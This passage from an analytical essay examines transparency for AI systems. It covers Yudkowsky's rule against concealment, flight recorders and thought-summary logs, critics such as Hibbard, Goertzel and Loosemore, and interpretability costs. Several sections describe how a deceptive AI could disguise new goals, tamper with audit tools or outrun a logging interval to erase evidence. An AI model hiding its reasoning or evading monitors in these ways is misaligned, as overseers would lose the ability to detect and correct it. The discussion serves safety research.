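Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that has lost its Friendly goals probably won't follow the rule, and that one still Friendly enough to follow it may not need it. Programmers therefore cannot rely on the rule to make a failed AI reveal itself.

He replied that the rule has its main effect earlier, while the AI is still sound. At that stage, the AI has reason to help its programmers build safeguards that its later versions cannot defeat. Similarly, an employee who knows that she may become addicted to gambling can ask the bank today to require a second signature on her withdrawals, which will protect the money even if she later stops wanting it protected.

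The best safeguard would stop only unjustified concealment, but nobody knows how to build it. Yudkowsky therefore preferred a safeguard that stops every attempt at concealment, even though it would sometimes stop a justified one. A safeguard that stops only the attempts the future AI itself considers unjustified would be nearly useless, because the programmers are mainly worried about a future AI whose judgment has failed.

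### The flight recorder

The flight recorder would let people rebuild the AI's exact state at any later moment from its first state and a log of every input it received. This requires deterministic hardware, on which the same state and the same input always lead to the same next state. Anyone can similarly reconstruct any position in a chess game from the list of moves, because the starting position and the rules never change. The log would have to include each change that programmers made to the code, and record each input's arrival time to the nearest tick of the computer's clock.

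The log would allow programmers to rerun the AI's whole history and confirm that nothing had influenced it except the recorded inputs. Yudkowsky thought it more important that the log would let them detect deception after the fact. Suppose an AI decides to disguise its new goals, does so within a second, and then appears normal. Without the log, programmers would have to notice the decision during that second, but with it they could search for the decision years later, using tools that did not exist at the time. To stay hidden, the AI would therefore have to disguise its thoughts from every tool people ever develop, as well as the ones they have now.

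The recorder must therefore be running from the first version of the AI that can change its own code, concepts or memories. It must also cover any earlier AI that could have passed something on to this one. Its storage must be write-once, read-many, so that neither the AI nor anyone on the project can alter the data. The recorder must capture incoming data before it reaches anything the AI controls.

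Yudkowsky added that people cannot fully trust a tool for searching the record if the AI could have touched it in any way, because a hostile AI might have made it overlook the evidence. People would have to develop these tools without the AI's help, which he expected programmers to find extremely onerous. This would be even harder today at a company like Anthropic, which says that its own model writes most of its code. A tool could not be fully trusted if the model had written any part of it, or perhaps even if the model had suggested a correction.

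### What the recorder costs and what it leaves unsolved

The recorder has to store every input with its timing, down to individual keystrokes, and the project has to document its hardware precisely enough for someone to reproduce or simulate it later. A full check of the record takes as much computing as the AI has used since it began running. Yudkowsky notes that this might take three years for a three-year-old project, and that the original machines might no longer exist.

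Snapshots of the AI's complete state reduce the computing needed to reconstruct a single moment, because the computer can start from the last snapshot before it. With weekly snapshots, reconstructing a moment takes at most a week's worth of the AI's computing, and half a week's on average. Separate machines can also run the segments between snapshots in parallel. But a search through all three years still takes three years' worth of computing in total just to recover the states, which someone then has to analyze.

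It is not clear that anyone could interpret what a recorder saves. It preserves a state without explaining it, so an auditor is in the same position as one with a complete copy of a neural network's weights. Future tools may do better, but people would have to finish developing them in time. The "potentially infinite" time that Yudkowsky says a recorder provides lasts only as long as people can still correct the AI.

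Yudkowsky thought the full recorder would relieve anxiety far more than it reduced risk. He thought a very well-funded project would still have good reason to build one, but doubted that the Singularity Institute could afford it. As a fallback, he recommended saving weekly snapshots. These could easily miss the moment when the AI formed its intention to hide, but the AI would still have to disguise whatever they did capture from all future tools.

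### The cheaper version and its three conditions

The rule against concealment is also useful for what Yudkowsky calls the "poor man's flight recorder". A sound AI helps its programmers build an automatic subsystem that writes human-readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI cannot alter. If the AI ever decides to hide something, the subsystem should record that decision before the AI can carry it out. A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, is a more recent record of roughly this kind.

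This recorder uses far fewer resources because it does not preserve everything. But whatever it leaves out cannot be recovered, so it works only if three conditions are met.

- **The wish to hide must be visible at the level being recorded.** If the summaries list the AI's plans, but the wish to hide affects only how it weighs one plan against another, the record will show nothing unusual.
- **A person using trusted tools must be able to recognize it.** Being able to read the words is not enough. Lenat's group could read H59 from the start and did not at first see what the rule was doing.
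- **It must reach the record before the AI can plan and carry out the concealment.** If the subsystem writes a summary every ten seconds and the AI can alter its own thoughts in two, it can remove the evidence before the next summary.

The conditions can conflict. A more detailed record is more likely to contain the wish to hide, but it is also longer and harder to understand, so a project that met the first condition by recording far more could fail the second. Shorter summaries are easier to read but leave out more.

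Yudkowsky wants the AI to help develop the recorder, which also creates a timing problem. Its help is safe if the AI is sound at that point, but an AI that has already gone wrong could help design summaries that conceal some of its thoughts. Programmers would therefore need some other reason to trust the AI before the recorder exists.

A recorder that meets all three conditions is still designed to catch deliberate concealment. H59's fault involved no concealment, so a search for a plan to deceive would have missed it. To catch such faults, people have to check the record for bad reasoning as well as dishonesty. Yudkowsky said only that the cheap version was "better than nothing", which seems fair for faults that an AI actively tries to hide.

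### Hibbard's critique

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, whose proposal for machines that value human happiness Yudkowsky later criticized, attacked the Singularity Institute's approach on two mailing lists. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, addressed both the 2001 book and a shorter set of guidelines based on it. (SIAI stands for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.)

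His first complaint was that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and would give them their own values, such as profit or military power. He wanted a public movement to push for regulation and a government agency to monitor AI development. He also found that the guidelines used words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and that nobody could apply the book's definition of Friendliness until an AI had become superintelligent. Until then, the programmers would decide what counted as Friendly, and their employers could tell them what to decide. He also thought the book's theory of intelligence relied too much on Bayesian reasoning and too little on learning from experience.

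Hibbard did not discuss the rule against concealment, but his political complaint applies to it. The rule makes the AI open only to its programmers. Yudkowsky's cycle of observing, comparing and correcting assumes that these programmers are competent and well-meaning. If they work for a company that wants the AI to favor its products, the cycle will make the AI better at favoring them, and everyone outside the company could remain as ignorant as before.

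Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He agreed that the terms needed better definitions and called the 2001 book "confessedly incomplete". He worried much less about bad intentions than about people who would destroy the world by accident because they did not understand what they were building. He also rejected the idea that government workers could look at an AI's design and tell what its morality would do. He argued that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves.

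This reply is a problem for the demand that AI be inspectable. If only people who could build a Friendly AI can judge one, then openness helps only its builders, and everyone else has to trust them. Hibbard answered on 11 May 2003 that people already expect officials to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants, though he did not claim that regulating AI would be simple. The comparison shows that officials can check a difficult technology when engineers can explain why it is safe. In 2003 nobody could explain this for an advanced AI, so the two men disagreed partly about whether anyone would learn how.

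In the same message Hibbard objected to making AI safe by "digging into the AI's reflective thought process". He argued that an AI's reasoning needs only to be accurate and that safety depends on the values it learns from. Durant Schoon, another member of the lists, defended Yudkowsky. He thought an AI that understood why it had its values could reconstruct them if something corrupted them. Hibbard replied on 16 May 2003 that an AI can judge values only by other values, so somebody has to specify the basic ones clearly. He added that once people have given a machine an intellect, "we will not be able to control its thoughts".

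Hibbard was right that an AI cannot work out what to value from accurate reasoning alone. But the rule against concealment requires only that people can read an AI's thoughts, not that they can control them. His own plan needs something similar to this rule. He admitted to Schoon that AIs might design successors with slightly different values, and that nothing could guarantee these values would stay in human interests. He hoped to prevent this by keeping humans "in the loop", where they could use rewards to protect themselves. They could do that only if they noticed that the values had shifted, and a capable successor's behavior might not reveal the shift until too late.

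In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) said that the Institute's newer theory no longer relied on the undefined terms but still gave too little weight to politics. He later campaigned for a different kind of transparency. His list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes a 2016 petition for transparent AI and a 2017 call for openness about "the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems". Such openness would let the public learn what a company is building and why, whereas Yudkowsky's rule would let the company learn what its AI is thinking, so an AI could meet either demand without meeting the other.

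### Yudkowsky's later verdict

Yudkowsky soon distanced himself from the 2001 book. In 2006 he asked people to redirect links from it to his new chapter on AI risk (quoted in Hibbard, 2006). In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote of this period, "I can't stand reading my old writing". His harshest criticism there was of his 1997 design, which he now thought would have wiped out the human species for no purpose.

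The essay weakens an assumption behind the 2001 rule against concealment, though it mentions neither the rule nor the flight recorder. Yudkowsky had come to picture an intelligent system as a process that steers the future towards whatever its utility function specifies. Some familiar ways of talking about AI then stopped making sense to him, such as saying that an AI realizes its goals are not what its programmers meant. The rule needs an AI that cares about this difference and wants help correcting it. On the later view, builders could not expect this attitude to come with intelligence. They would have to specify it, and they could get it wrong like any other goal.

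His readers were divided. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a forum thread from about a decade after the book appeared, one commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that the book was obsolete but knew people at the Institute who thought it made important points found nowhere else. Another said that a later theory had largely replaced it. In that theory, an AI would extrapolate what people want instead of carrying out their literal wishes.

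Yudkowsky's change of mind affects the flight recorder less, because the recorder requires a complete log and tools that the AI has not touched, and neither depends on what the AI wants. The less resource-intensive version falls in between, because it needs an AI that is willing to help build it but can keep working after the AI is no longer willing.

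## What makes a design principled

A flight recorder would let people read what an AI had been thinking, but they would still need a reason to expect that way of thinking to give good results. Much of Yudkowsky's 2001 book is about a goal system whose builders could give such a reason.

### Four programs at a bank

Suppose the bank from the earlier example runs four programs. One sorts loan applications by date of arrival. It takes them one at a time and places each just before the first application in its list that arrived later, or at the end if there is none. A list of one application is in order, and each placement keeps the list in order, because everything before the new application arrived no later and everything after it arrived later. So the bank knows that the method will sort any number of applications, even a million, though it may never have tried that many.

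The bank's rule base scores applicants with 100,000 rules, which staff have added one by one after complaints and bad loans. A typical rule adds three points if the applicant is a dentist who has moved house twice since 2019. Anyone can read a rule, and the file may record who added it and why, but nobody can explain why the rules together should give the right decisions. Checking all of the roughly five billion pairs of rules, at one pair a second without a break, would take a person about 158 years. The bank could justify an equally long table of 100,000 repayments if one formula produced every entry, because it could justify them all by justifying the formula.

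A training method can be principled even when the network it produces is not. For example, builders can train a neural network by gradient descent to predict which borrowers will default. A program repeatedly calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the network's error on past loans, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The builders can explain why the error falls, and they can use loans kept out of the training to estimate how well the network will do on similar applicants. But neither the explanation nor the estimate shows whether the network relies on income, addresses or something else.

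The last program is an evolved formula. A computer generated thousands of random formulas, checked how well each would have predicted past defaults, kept the best, changed copies of them at random and repeated the process. The winning formula fits on one line and divides the applicant's income by the number of letters in her street's name. The builders know that it survived because it scored well, but they have no idea why it should work next year.

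| Program | Can people read it? | Can its builders say why it should work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | Yes | Yes, for every possible list |
| Rule base | Yes, one rule at a time | No, only why staff added each rule |
| Neural network | Only as numbers | Only why training reduces its error |
| Evolved formula | Yes | Only why it beat the other formulas |

A design is principled if people have a sound reason to expect correct results from it, so an evolved program could become principled later. If evolutionary search produced a sorting routine and a mathematician then proved it correct, the routine would be as principled as one designed by a person.

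Such a reason becomes more valuable when a program changes. The bank could speed up its sorting program by changing how it searches for the right place in the list, and the proof would still hold, because it requires only that the program find that place. If somebody deletes a rule from the rule base, no comparable reason shows which decisions will stay sound, so the bank has to test everything again.

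Some researchers who build large neural networks describe them much as the bank's builders would. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who called it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Some academics object that this treats a known mechanism as a mystery, since people wrote the equations and can follow every multiplication. People do know the arithmetic, but knowing it does not tell them what training has put into the weights.

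### Wanting things only for a reason

In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a "cleanly causal" goal system, which contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions. A subgoal is just a belief that one event will lead to another. For example, if an AI's supergoal is to help people, learning medicine is a subgoal for as long as the AI believes that learning it would let it help more of them.

He described the mathematics in words. In symbols, the desirability of an action *a* is

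D(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × V(*w*),

where the sum runs over every state of the world *w* that might result. P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of that state if the AI takes the action, and V(*w*) adds up how far the state fulfills each supergoal, weighted by how much that supergoal matters. Subgoals do not appear in the formula. An AI with limited computing power needs them as shortcuts, since it can't work through every possible future.

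These shortcuts can mislead even when each one is usually right. For example, taking the bus usually gets a woman to the city center, and being in the center usually gets her to work on time, but the bus always arrives too late for work. A system that passed value back along each link separately would assign value to taking the bus as a way to be on time. A clean system would assign it no value for that purpose, because it values the bus only as far as the bus leads to the final goal.

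Suppose programmers want a young AI to spend most of its effort on improving itself instead of helping the few people it can reach. They could make self-improvement a supergoal and rank it above Friendliness. Yudkowsky called this an incorrect hack. The programmers want the AI to improve because a more capable Friendly AI would later benefit more people, so they should give it that belief and let self-improvement follow as a subgoal of Friendliness. The two versions might behave alike for years, but if an improvement would harm people, only the AI with self-improvement as a supergoal would still have a reason to make it.

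Yudkowsky thought that if programmers cannot find such a chain of reasons for something they want, this is a sign that the AI lacks some important part or that they have not fully documented their own motives. His design therefore requires programmers to know why they want each thing the AI does.

### The AI that wanted a loud noise

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with an AI whose goal is to hear a loud noise. On a stormy night, after the programmers have gone home, it has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor. It learns that noises often follow flashes within thirty seconds, and that brighter flashes bring louder noises sooner. It has also learned that flashing the monitor lights up the room a little.

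Suppose the AI is 80% confident that flashing the monitor causes noises, and that if it does, a noise follows 95% of the time. A flash then has a 76% chance of producing a noise. If a noise earns 100 points and each flash loses 1, a flash has an expected value of 75 points, so the AI flashes the monitor, but nothing happens.

Out of 100 possible worlds, flashes cause noises in 80, and in 76 of those the AI would have heard one. It heard nothing, which leaves 4 worlds in which its hypothesis is true and 20 in which it is false. Its confidence therefore falls to 4 in 24, or about 17%. A second flash is still worth trying, but if that fails too, a third is not.

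| Failed flashes so far | Confidence that flashes cause noises | Value of another flash, less its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 75 |
| 1 | 17% | 15 |
| 2 | 1% | slightly below 0 |

(These figures leave out the small chance that real lightning strikes at the same moment, which Yudkowsky included.)

He compared this AI with a system that comes to value whatever it associates with something it already values, and then keeps valuing it. Because noises have followed flashes, that system comes to value flashes. It keeps flashing the monitor even though no noise ever comes.

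A programmer could read both systems. In the associative one, she would find a strong link between flashes and noises, which fully explains the flashing but makes no prediction that silence could prove wrong. The causal AI was also mistaken, since lightning causes both the flash and the thunder, but its mistake was a belief about what would happen, so two failures were enough to correct it.

The associative system is a weak comparison, though. Programs that learn from rewards normally lower the value of an action when the expected reward does not arrive, so they would also stop flashing the monitor. The causal AI's remaining advantage is that its records would show which belief it had given up.

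An AI that gives up after two failures can still stay curious, Yudkowsky argued, if its programmers tell it in advance that exploration often leads nowhere. Suppose they tell it that exploring leads to a very valuable discovery about once in 1,000 tries, and it is 98% confident that this is true. After 1,694 failures in a row, it will still be 90% confident. Each failure is very weak evidence against a predicted success rate of 0.1%, though it would be strong evidence against a predicted rate of 95%. The programmers must be honest about such figures, because if one in five of the statements they call 99% certain turns out to be false, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%.

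### What selection erases

The bank's evolved formula could lose the bank money. Yudkowsky also considered what might happen if people evolved a whole AI by making many copies of it, changing the copies at random, and keeping those that play chess best. The AI might at first want to reproduce, and play well because only winners get copied. After enough generations it would just want to win at chess, since that goal is simpler and wins as many games. It would evolve an instinct to protect its pawns but none to protect its own memory, which no game threatens.

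Selection can remove anything the test does not measure. Suppose the original AI checks whether its plans would hurt anyone, and that copies without this check leave 1% more descendants per generation (an invented figure) because they spend all their computing power on chess. If one copy in 100 lacks the check at the start, 99 in 100 will lack it after about 920 generations. The people running the experiment would see only that the AI had become slightly better at chess. If the check used no computing power, selection would not remove it, but it also would not remove copies in which a random change had broken the check.

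Builders could test whether a system keeps the check as well as how well it plays chess. Yudkowsky agreed that selection can preserve a feature if the tests reward it and exercise it in varied situations, but he doubted that any tests could be as varied as the real world. A system that improves itself by designing its own changes can also protect the check another way. If it has information about the check's purpose, it can predict that a change would break the check and reject that change.

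He wrote that a project using evolution would "probably work out okay" if it evolved only separate components, protected the goal system and took several other precautions. He also suggested screening each change twice, first with a tenth of the available computing power and then with all of it, and stopping the project if a harmful change ever got past the first screen. He expected about a thousand harmful changes to get past only the first screen before one got past both. This assumes that faults range fairly smoothly from easy to hard to detect. A kind of fault that neither screen can recognize would pass both without warning.

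His main advice was not to use evolution. Like evolution, gradient descent keeps whatever improves a measured score, so part of his argument applies to neural networks too, although gradient descent does not make random changes. The evolutionary coding agents of 2025, in which a language model proposes the changes, are closer to what he called directed evolution. He thought directed evolution could be made safer than blind evolution, though still less safe than an AI that redesigns itself with understanding.

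### How Yudkowsky's view changed

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a clean design but expected little from mathematical proof. His "Law of Pragmatism" held that any form of thinking that people could formalize mathematically or implement in a provably correct way was "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". He therefore treated the formula for desirability only as a standard. The working system would be full of shortcuts, and the AI would treat its departures from the formula as faults to reduce.

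Three years later, Yudkowsky gave proof a much larger role. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He wrote that builders must first be able to keep a "well-specified abstract invariant" in a goal system that modifies itself. An invariant is something that stays the same through every change. In the bank's sorting program, the invariant is that the list is in order, and each insertion preserves that order. In a self-modifying AI, the invariant would be what the AI aims at.

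The essay contrasts this with several ways of wiping out the human species, which Yudkowsky called an easier problem. One is to find a few things that work, without necessarily understanding why, and combine them into something that improves itself. Another is to design a coherent system that has no fixed target and only some probability of modifying itself successfully. His example was directed evolution. A third is to build an AI that preserves its target with near certainty at every step, but without understanding enough to choose a target that does what the programmers think it does.

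So Yudkowsky no longer thought a coherent design was enough, and he didn't think proof was enough either. Suppose programmers give an AI the target of having people press a reward button, and the AI can prove that each of its successors will keep this target. According to the essay, such an AI might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. Its proofs would be correct, but they would ensure that every successor kept the mistaken target. Yudkowsky thought that keeping an invariant was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and that the hard part was finding one that would not kill everybody.

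In 2008 he criticized people who liked neural networks because the networks solved problems without anyone knowing how. A forum thread about his post of 7 December that year, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, summarizes its lesson as the claim that real progress requires truly understanding what you are trying to make. One reader disagreed, writing that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though nobody understands them.

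Events have supported that reader's view. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and Yudkowsky said in a 2023 talk that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. In another 2008 post, he wrote that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, but added that this alone did not justify any particular conclusion. His readers still disagree about whether he was predicting that neural networks would fail. Some think he meant only that resembling the brain was a poor reason to expect success, and that success without understanding would be bad for safety.

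His concern about safety does not depend on the answer. People have built capable systems without knowing why they work, but this does not show that anyone can predict what such a system will do after it changes itself.

### Teaching, experiment and inherited designs

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised the 2001 book, thinks that safety could come from how people raise an AI. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) responds to the argument that most possible minds would be indifferent to people by saying that an AI people have engineered and taught is not a random mind, and neither are its descendants. He also doubts that an AI needs an explicit utility function, which can miss what its designers meant. It might instead learn complicated human values by living among people, much as a child learns what cruelty is without hearing a definition. To find out whether such an AI might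 turn on its makers, he suggests experiments with AIs less intelligent than people, in which researchers vary how closely each AI is tied to its makers and observe when it turns on them.

This approach has a strength, because nobody has managed to write down everything that people value. Goertzel also gives a reason to doubt that an AI should preserve one target forever. He argues that a system that must keep its utility function through every change could lose a competition to one that is free to design any successor.

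But he accepts that an AI with human-friendly goals and complete freedom to modify itself will probably stop pursuing them eventually. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how likely this is to kill everyone. People who raised an AI his way would therefore need to notice when its values changed, and they could not look them up in its code. His experiments might reveal which kinds of upbringing lead to trouble, but the experiments could not include actions that only a much more capable successor could take.

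Richard Loosemore, who argued with Yudkowsky on the SL4 mailing list, thought it was a mistake to try to derive intelligence from principles. In a complex system, as he uses the term, people may know every rule the parts follow and still be unable to work out how the whole will behave. In the Game of Life, for example, each square on a grid turns on or off depending on how many of its eight neighbors are on, yet the usual way to find out what a large pattern will do is to run it. If minds are like this, a builder could understand every mechanism and still not know whether together they would produce an intelligent or a safe AI. Loosemore wanted researchers to vary the mechanisms systematically and observe the results.

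In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore accuses his opponents of mistaking a formalism that roughly describes a system for the mechanism inside it. He compares them to astronomers who kept adding epicycles, small extra circles, to make their theory fit the planets' motions. Yudkowsky granted that real-world intelligence has subtleties that standard Bayesian decision theory leaves out.

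The criticism seems fair as applied to the clean goal system. The formula describes how an ideal AI would choose, but it does not show that a working AI full of shortcuts would stay close to that ideal. It is harder to say whether intelligence is complex in Loosemore's sense. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, another supplement to the 2025 book, points out that scientists have often been wrong to call something beyond explanation. Many once believed that chemistry and physics could never account for life. This is a reason to expect that people can eventually understand intelligence, but they may not do so before they build a very capable AI.

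Even if Loosemore is right, builders can sometimes prove a limit on a system whose behavior they cannot predict. In the Game of Life, each square depends only on itself and its immediate neighbors, so anyone can know without running a pattern that it cannot spread by more than one square per step.

Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes engineers who use rigorous theory to select a design and then build it. In a commentary published with the chapter in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, the philosopher Colin Allen objected that engineers, like evolution, modify past designs. They choose an existing platform and repeatedly test and refine it, with no guarantee of the best result. He compared Yudkowsky's warnings to the advice "buy low, sell high", which is correct but doesn't tell anyone where to begin. Allen also expected a top-down AI that reasons explicitly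 to fail in different ways from one that relies on implicit, bottom-up processes. He thought the risks might differ depending on whether superhuman AI developed from self-driving cars or from military robots.

Allen describes ordinary engineering accurately, but an inherited design can still be principled. Bridge engineers copy older bridges and test their materials, but they also know how weight passes through a beam, so they can tell whether a test on a small beam applies to a larger one. If a self-improving AI changes in ways that no such theory covers, its builders cannot tell which of their earlier tests still apply. Allen's question about where to begin is still a good one, because a principled design will not make any actual AI safer if nobody knows how to start on it.

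Kristinn Thórisson and Eric Nivel's AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) is one possible starting point. It learns from experience and stores its knowledge as many small models, each of which predicts one event from another. It can use a model forwards to predict and backwards to plan. It can also inspect its models and drop those that predict badly, much as Yudkowsky's causal AI abandons its theory of thunder. The programmers cannot justify each model in advance, since the system learns most of them itself, but they can explain why dropping bad predictors should improve its knowledge.

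AERA could still end up with the same problem as the bank's rule base. If it learned 100,000 models, a person could read any one of them without knowing what they would do together. A system's ability to inspect its own knowledge also does not automatically make that knowledge clear to people.

### Whether safety requires a principled design

Nobody has built a highly capable AI whose makers can explain why every part of it works, so there is no record showing that such systems are safer. People who call for such a system argue that tests of today's system cannot cover the situations its successors will face. If they are right, people need some other reason to expect a successor to stay safe. One way to get it is to design the whole system on known principles. Another is to find out afterwards why an evolved or trained system works, as when a mathematician proves an existing sorting routine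 correct. A third is to leave the system unexplained and prove a limit on what it can do, as with a line of code that blocks every loan above half a million dollars, whatever the bank's neural network computes.

Whenever people rely on a claim about what an AI will do in untested situations, somebody should be able to explain why the claim is true. This requirement is easier to defend than requiring every part of an AI to be principled, which seems more than safety needs. Goertzel's experiments and the testing Allen describes can help people find that explanation, and in some cases a simple limit will be enough.

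The work this limited demand requires of builders depends on what the AI can change. The cap on loans holds as long as the neural network cannot edit the line of code that enforces it. If the network can edit that line, the bank also needs a reason, based on the network itself, to believe that it won't.

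## What transparency costs, and what it is weighed against

A bank that wants to know why its lending program will behave well may have to accept a less accurate program, or wait while its staff study the one it has. Builders weigh transparency against such losses of performance and time, and against other things people want from AI, such as consistent decisions and resistance to cheating. The loss of performance is the most debated of these trade-offs.

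### The common view of performance

Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, summarizes a common view among researchers that tests give some confidence in a black box, but people who can see inside a system have more ways to check it. Many of the most useful methods, however, are among the least transparent. Muehlhauser quotes Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that neural networks predict well but are hard to interpret, while decision trees, linear models and rule-based systems are easier to interpret but usually predict less well.

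Muehlhauser concluded that in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or do irreversible damage, reliability should come before capability. This need not mean accepting more failures. Suppose a neural network misses 10 of every 1,000 dangerous faults in a chemical plant and a decision tree misses 30. An engineer who reads the tree might notice that it never checks the pressure at one valve, and that 25 of the 30 missed faults start there. If she adds an alarm to that valve, the tree and alarm together will miss only 5. She might not know where to put an alarm to catch the 10 faults the network misses.

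Muehlhauser himself had doubts about the common view. A logical system with 200 rules may be clearer than a 200-node Bayesian network (a diagram of which facts make which others more likely), but he was unsure that this would hold for 100,000 of each. People can at least use the Bayesian network to calculate how probable a fact is, which they can't always do with the rules. He also doubted that the usual categories predict transparency well, since both methods can in principle represent the same probabilistic model of the world.

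He was still unsure how much depends on the tool people use to look inside a system. He mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear display. A system can contain the information a person needs without presenting it in a usable form. If better displays can make the same system easier to inspect, then some of the apparent drawbacks of transparency come from poor tools, and builders could reduce them without giving up any performance.

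### Two claims that openness is cheap

Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim in 2001. He wrote that a well-designed AI with a clean goal system would "never be more than 1% slower" than an AI with an associational goal system, such as the one that kept flashing its monitor.

He reasoned that a clean system's main extra work is to check, before any major action, that the action still serves the goals above it. On fast hardware, this should take almost no computing time. He also denied that the extra work would grow disproportionately as the system grew. For example, if an associational system needed 10,000 steps to handle 10,000 items, a clean one would never need 10,000 squared, or 100 million.

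He offered the claim as a challenge and did not test it. He also acknowledged that the AI might need shortcuts if the checks slowed it down too much, and these would cause some mistakes. The 1% also covers only the goal system, so an AI could have perfectly clean goals and still recognize faces with a neural network that nobody understands.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) used evidence from systems in use to call it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of each person's age and number of past arrests. She argues that complex models often do no better than simple ones on such data.

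One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. A method called CORELS produced a list of three rules that was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest.

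A long form also creates more chances for error. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each entry, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one mistake.

CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

The number λ sets how much accuracy the builder will give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose a list of 3 rules gets 34% of cases wrong and a list of 20 gets 32% wrong. If λ is 0.01, the short list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.52, so the method chooses the short list. If λ is 0.001, the scores are 0.343 and 0.340, so it chooses the long list. If none of the longer lists is more accurate than the short one, choosing the short list loses no accuracy.

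Rudin thinks readability can improve accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Comparing methods on the same fixed data leaves out this benefit.

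She accepts that readable models can take more work. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computing problem, and someone who knows the field well has to decide what counts as readable. She argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model is worse than the extra work.

We can't infer much about large language models from either claim. Yudkowsky assumes an AI with an explicit goal system, whereas a language model's tendencies come from training and aren't in a separate part of the code that a programmer could tidy up. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from data that people have already divided into meaningful columns, but a language model receives text and has to learn for itself which features matter in judging whether an argument is sound. Rudin argues that builders can make even image recognition partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but recognizing images is a much narrower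 task than writing programs.

### What a readable language model costs

Developers can try to keep a model's chain of thought readable, which has drawbacks, or they can try to make the network itself easier to read. One way to make the network easier to read is weight-sparse training, which sets most of its weights to exactly zero. Each part of the network then receives input from far fewer others, so a person has fewer connections to trace.

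*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared sparse language models with ordinary ones that predicted text equally well. Circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. But the paper describes such models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

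The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that sparse training still needs substantially more computing power than ordinary training. It also notes that a larger sparse model can have smaller and clearer circuits than a smaller one that performs equally well. A developer can therefore make a model more readable by using more computing power instead of giving up performance, but so far only in small models. Researchers find it hard to keep a model readable once it has more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A network with 50 million nonzero weights has 5 billion weights in total if 1% of them are nonzero.

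Some changes make a model easier to interpret with less loss of performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a 2022 method that changed one mathematical function inside the network. More of the network's units then each responded to a single recognizable concept, and the model predicted language as well as before. The paper also describes 2026 work by Drori that joins a sparse core, which does the reasoning, to an ordinary dense part that produces the output. This recovers some of the performance lost with full sparsity, but people can read only the core as they would a fully sparse model.

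Developers might also keep their capable model and train a sparse one to imitate it, which the 2025 paper proposes as a way to study existing models. Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies here. A sparse model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in the remaining cases, and people may not know which cases those are. Even when the two models agree, they may reach the answer in different ways. If the sparse model copied the original perfectly, developers could use it instead of the original.

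All of this work uses research models. It gives an idea of how much developers give up for readability, but it does not show that any company would give up that much in its main product.

### Consistent decisions and resistance to cheating

Bostrom and Yudkowsky list six criteria for an AI that takes over work with social consequences: responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability, and a tendency not to "make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". Transparency clearly helps with auditability, and it helps a rejected applicant who wants to know what went wrong, but its effect on the other criteria is less simple.

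In courts, predictability can conflict with correcting faults. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that an engineer might be baffled that courts follow precedent, since this ties the future to the past while technology keeps improving. They answer that the legal system's job is to be predictable, not necessarily to find the best arrangement for society.

Suppose inspectors find a small fault in the bank's lending program every month, and the bank fixes each one immediately. The program becomes fairer, but a couple saving for a house can no longer tell what they will need to qualify next year. A self-improving system could change its rules much more often. The bank could save its corrections for one announced date each year, but until then it would knowingly make some bad decisions.

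Openness can also make decisions easier to predict. Judges publish their reasons as well as their rulings, so a lawyer can estimate how a court will treat a new kind of case. A bank would help its customers more by publishing its program's reasons and giving notice before changing them than by keeping them secret, even if the program had been consistent so far.

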